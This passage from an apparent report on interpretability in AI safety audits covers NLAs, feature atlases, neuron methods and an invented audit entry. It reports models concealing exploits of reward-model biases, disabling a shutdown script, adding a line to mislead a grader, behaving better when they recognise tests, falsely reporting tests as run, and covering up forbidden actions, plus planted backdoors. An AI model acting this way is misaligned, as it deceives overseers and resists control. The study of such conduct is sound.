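| The label coincides with naming a group | Compare the probabilities of fixed answers such as "A" and "B", so that choosing does not require a group's name |
| More refusals look like less bias | Count choices and refusals separately, and include questions that a fair model should answer |
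| Broken text looks fair or safe | Read replies to the test questions, report how many are broken, and never count them as successes |
| One random set makes the selected heads look special | Use many sets from the same layers, and report their range and the direction of each changed reply |
| A failed intervention looks like a null result | Confirm during the run that the output probabilities change, and include a positive control |
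| A smaller gap hides an unchanged preference | Report both probabilities and their ratio, and test on a second benchmark |
| An unsigned measure hides the direction of an effect | Report whether each head promotes or suppresses the behaviour, and whether removing it raises or lowers the rate |
| The important heads depend on the ablation method | Repeat the ranking with a second method, and test the heads together on new prompts |
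| Suppressing a feature works for an unrelated reason | Suppress random features equally strongly, and measure performance on other tasks |

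## What component evidence adds to a safety review

Safety reviewers judge a model mainly by its outputs. They look at its internals when the outputs leave a question open, such as why the model ignored the result of a calculation or whether it recognized a test. Little of this internal evidence seems to concern individual heads or neurons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes findings from Anthropic's pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. These findings come from whole activations, learned features and steering vectors (directions that researchers add to the residual stream to change behaviour), and none is about a specific head or neuron.

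Internal evidence of any kind can serve four purposes, which become more demanding down the table.

| Use | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | What should we test next? | A lead that another method can check. A false lead only wastes time. |
| Explaining an incident | Why did the model do this on this occasion? | An intervention that changes the outcome as the explanation predicts, and tests of rival explanations |
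| Checking a fix | Has the behaviour gone, or only its usual cause? | Tests of the modified model on new prompts, and a search for backups |
| Supporting a claim of absence | Could the model do this in any situation that matters? | Coverage of those situations, and a method that rarely misses the behaviour |

### Suggesting hypotheses

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few short passages of text and back again. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes an explanation. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces an estimate ĥ. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², and the usual score is

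FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and the NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. The audited model stays frozen, but the auditor needs its weights and enough compute to train the copies.

This training does not reward statements for being true, and the explanations often contain false details about the prompt. Given a passage on Korean history, an NLA might name a source that the passage never mentions. Statements about the general theme and statements that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable.

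Even so, NLAs have produced useful leads. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the explanations referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

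They also tested NLAs on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden objective was already known. Marks and colleagues built this model in 2025 for an auditing game, in which investigators try to discover an objective that other researchers have trained into a model. They first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's replies during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to find out that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models.

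Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an AI agent on the task with different sets of tools. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. In an earlier version of the game, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the synthetic documents and failed with one trained without them. The new comparison used general text for both tools, which is closer to what an outside auditor would have.

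The NLA's two halves started as copies of the misaligned model, so the verbalizer's weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. An explanation that names the study is therefore good evidence about what the model learned, but weaker evidence that the activation carried the information. Running the same verbalizer on activations from the model before its misaligned training would help show whether the information came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights.

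When agents could search only the first-stage training data, which included the synthetic documents, they found those documents almost immediately with an ordinary text search for something like "reward model", and the NLA added nothing. Internal methods are most useful to auditors who don't have the training data.

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) use learned features to compare a new model with previously studied models. They train a dictionary of 65,536 features on four reference models, then fit a linear map from those features to the new model's activations. A second dictionary covers what the map doesn't reproduce, so anything peculiar to the new model should appear there.

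In one experiment, researchers planted three unusual objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in a Mistral model and a Qwen model. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, and an intervention at run time stopped the behaviour completely. On Mistral, neither an ordinary sparse autoencoder nor a dictionary trained on a pair of models managed this. The matched controls also stayed at zero, but they had no planted behaviour to begin with, so they are weak evidence about side effects.

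Wu and Che also examined Qwen2.5-7B without planting anything in it. The map left 73% of the variance in its activations unexplained, compared with 31% to 41% for the four reference models. The second dictionary pointed to text that justified emergency powers, media suspensions and limits on individual rights. Steering along those features changed how the model framed political questions but did not affect its responses to 100 unrelated prompts. This is a useful lead, but part of the 73% may arise because Qwen is hard to reconstruct in general. It was also the hardest model to reconstruct when it served as a reference model, with 53% unexplained, probably because a few of its activation dimensions are extremely large.

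The strongest evidence for using components comes from neurons. In their second post on the subject, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they write, with no further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including planted backdoors. This comparison requires the base model, which an auditor may not have.

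### Explaining an incident

Explaining a past incident requires ruling out other explanations, and the most important of these is often deliberate deception. In an audit of Opus 4.6, auditors gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model registering the mismatch, without having planned to deceive.

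They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how learned features affect an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem, before the tool ran, and influenced the final answer more than the "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result. The hypothesis came from text produced from whole activations and was then tested using learned features. Neither method identified which heads carried 491 forward, but that hardly matters for deciding whether the model had planned a lie.

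In another test, the prompt asked for an odd number while a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation at one token, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change, which is decent evidence that the information about rewards affected its choice. However, the original behaviour varied with the size of the reward and did not seem to occur through the public interface.

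Some incidents do not require internal evidence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's written reasoning showed confusion about two conflicting instructions. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation.

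Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Mythos Preview audit, a model used a macro after being told not to, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Its output gave no reason for the line, but the NLA's explanations described it as a way to mislead a grader.

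Evidence about components is more valuable when the rival explanations propose different mechanisms. For example, Goel and colleagues needed to know whether harm pressure acted through attention or through a later reversal of the answer, and they could not have determined this from the outputs alone.

### Checking that a fix worked

Self-repair matters most when an auditor plans to fix the model, because the change may activate backup components that were dormant before. A missed backup matters little when the auditor is only looking for leads, and an explanation of a past incident can leave out a backup that was dormant at the time.

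An auditor who disabled the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small and monitored only those heads would report complete success, even though the model keeps most of its preference for the right name. If that preference were a dangerous behaviour, the fix would have removed little of it.

Testing the outputs would expose a failure that large. Partial self-repair is more troublesome because its strength varies greatly from token to token, as Rushing and Nanda found. A fix could therefore pass on the test prompts and fail on others where the backups respond more strongly. This is an inference from experiments on name completion and ordinary text, none of which tested a developer's safety fix.

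Retraining can produce a similar false success. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, a procedure called unlearning. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The unlearning that generalized best seemed to work like a backdoor, in which certain inputs switch on a learned response. Examining neurons helped show how each type of method lowered the model's accuracy and whether the knowledge remained.

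Incomplete unlearning differs from self-repair because the original knowledge stays in place. Both can lead a reviewer to conclude that a model has lost an ability when only one route to it is blocked, but they need different tests. For a disabled head, the auditor should search the modified model for components whose effects have grown. For an unlearned fact, the auditor should try to recover it by decoding it from the activations, rewording the question, or briefly retraining a copy of the model.

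### Claiming that a behaviour is absent

Reviewers of Opus 4.6 wanted to know whether it suspected it was being tested, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each reply, generated an explanation for each token, and flagged the reply if any explanation mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 4% of transcripts from real coding sessions. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing.

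The rates also moved as expected when the team steered the model towards or away from suspecting a test, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. So a high rate is good evidence that the model represents the situation as a test.

A low rate is much weaker evidence. In one evaluation, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model mentioned a test in more replies than the NLA flagged. Sampling accounts for some of the misses. If 20 tokens in a 4,000-token reply carry the signal, a random sample of 50 tokens has only a 22% chance of including any of them. However, even the explanations of tokens next to the model's written statements did not mention a test.

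A reviewer can also miss evidence because of the layer they choose. In the hidden-objective model, an NLA trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network described individual biases but never mentioned reward models, while one trained just before the midpoint did mention them. A reviewer who tried only the later layer could have concluded that the model had no information about reward models.

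Behavioural tests have limits too. If a behaviour does not occur in 300 independent trials, its true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no occurrences, and the result still covers only the kinds of prompts in the test. The certified claims of He and colleagues have the same restriction.

Researchers once hoped that fully explaining the mechanism would remove this restriction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes that hope as reverse-engineering a model fully enough to be sure it contains no deception, and considers it too narrow an aim for the field. According to the interviewer Wiblin, Nanda no longer sees a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

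### Disagreement over priorities

The DeepMind team that Nanda leads announced in December 2025 that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems with whatever method works, starting with the simplest. It now measures progress on "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a more distant goal.

In an Anthropic audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They derived the vector from the difference between prompts that described a test and prompts that described real use, so they did not need to explain any heads or circuits. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had worked on for years, did no better than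 this method.

The other reason was the team's own experience. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, but felt they had learned little about whether the tools were useful. When they switched to practical tasks, they found that autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but performed worse than simpler methods when the researcher already knew what to look for.

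The team also doubts that GPT-2 small and other tiny models are good places to start, because their quirks may not carry over to frontier models. This is a serious objection to the evidence for component-level auditing, because the only circuit with labelled backups is in GPT-2 small. The team has the same concern about models with planted behaviours, though it praises the hidden-objective game as a test of understanding.

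Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on December 3, 2026. The team had mainly aimed to decompose models into components and explain how they interact. Lindsey writes that it now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and new research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. The team wants monitors that read activations because written reasoning may become less informative. There have also been more incidents to investigate, including models launching cyberattacks on real systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions.

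Critics worry that this approach will miss important discoveries. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that it is almost impossible to predict the practical value of the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work this way. The DeepMind team concedes that this might be right and wants some of the field to keep doing open-ended research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that comparing interpretability with methods that need fewer resources on practical scores favors whichever methods score best, and these may not be the ones that produce understanding. It also objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led an NLA to its explanation.

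Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs describe what an activation encodes but cannot show what algorithm the model runs or how representations combine across layers. The model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor, even when mechanistic methods can detect it.

Cammarata is more optimistic about mechanisms, arguing that neurons are far more readable than researchers had thought. Tigges and colleagues at the same company, Goodfire, used descriptions of neurons to write text that activated them more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. A similar method might help auditors find rare prompts that trigger a dangerous behaviour, although this is much harder than activating a neuron. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has an interest in the optimistic view. According to The Information's *The Controversial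 AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, which suggests that commercial demand for this kind of research remains.

The DeepMind team's advice to try simple methods first is sensible for a review with a deadline. Studying mechanisms is most justified for checking fixes, because a reviewer who doesn't know how a model produced a behaviour will struggle to judge whether the model could produce it another way.

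### A model audit entry

The entry below uses invented figures for a model with 1,024 attention heads. The model sometimes reports that it has run software tests when it has not, and its developer plans to prevent this by disabling a few heads. The auditors used one set of coding tasks to choose the heads and measured the results on 400 others, 50 from each of eight templates.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
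| Claim | Disabling six heads in version 3.2 lowers the rate of false test reports from 38% to 3% on held-out tasks. The auditors do not claim that the model has lost the ability to make such reports. |
| Intervention | Replace the six heads' outputs at every token with averages over 2,000 coding conversations, in the version intended for release. |
| Controls | Of 100 random sets of six heads from the same layers, the best lowered the rate to 29% (p = 1/101, or about 0.01). Accuracy on other coding tasks fell from 71% to 70%. Two people read all 400 replies and found no broken text. |
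| Backup search | Disabling the first four heads lowered the rate only to 15%. The auditors ranked the other 1,020 by how much their effects had grown, and two passed a freezing test. With all six disabled, removing the remaining heads in blocks of about 16 never lowered the rate by more than one further point. |
| Uncertainty | 12 false reports in 400 tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.7% to 5.2%. Seven of the 12 came from one template. |
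| Not tested | MLP layers as backups; heads in different blocks that cover for each other; languages other than English; conversations longer than 8,000 tokens; the effect of further training; what the six heads compute |

The rate is still 14% on the template with seven false reports, compared with 1.4% on the other seven templates. The developer should find out why before relying on the fix. If the auditors disable more heads in response, they will need new tasks for the final measurement, because the current tasks will have influenced which heads they chose.
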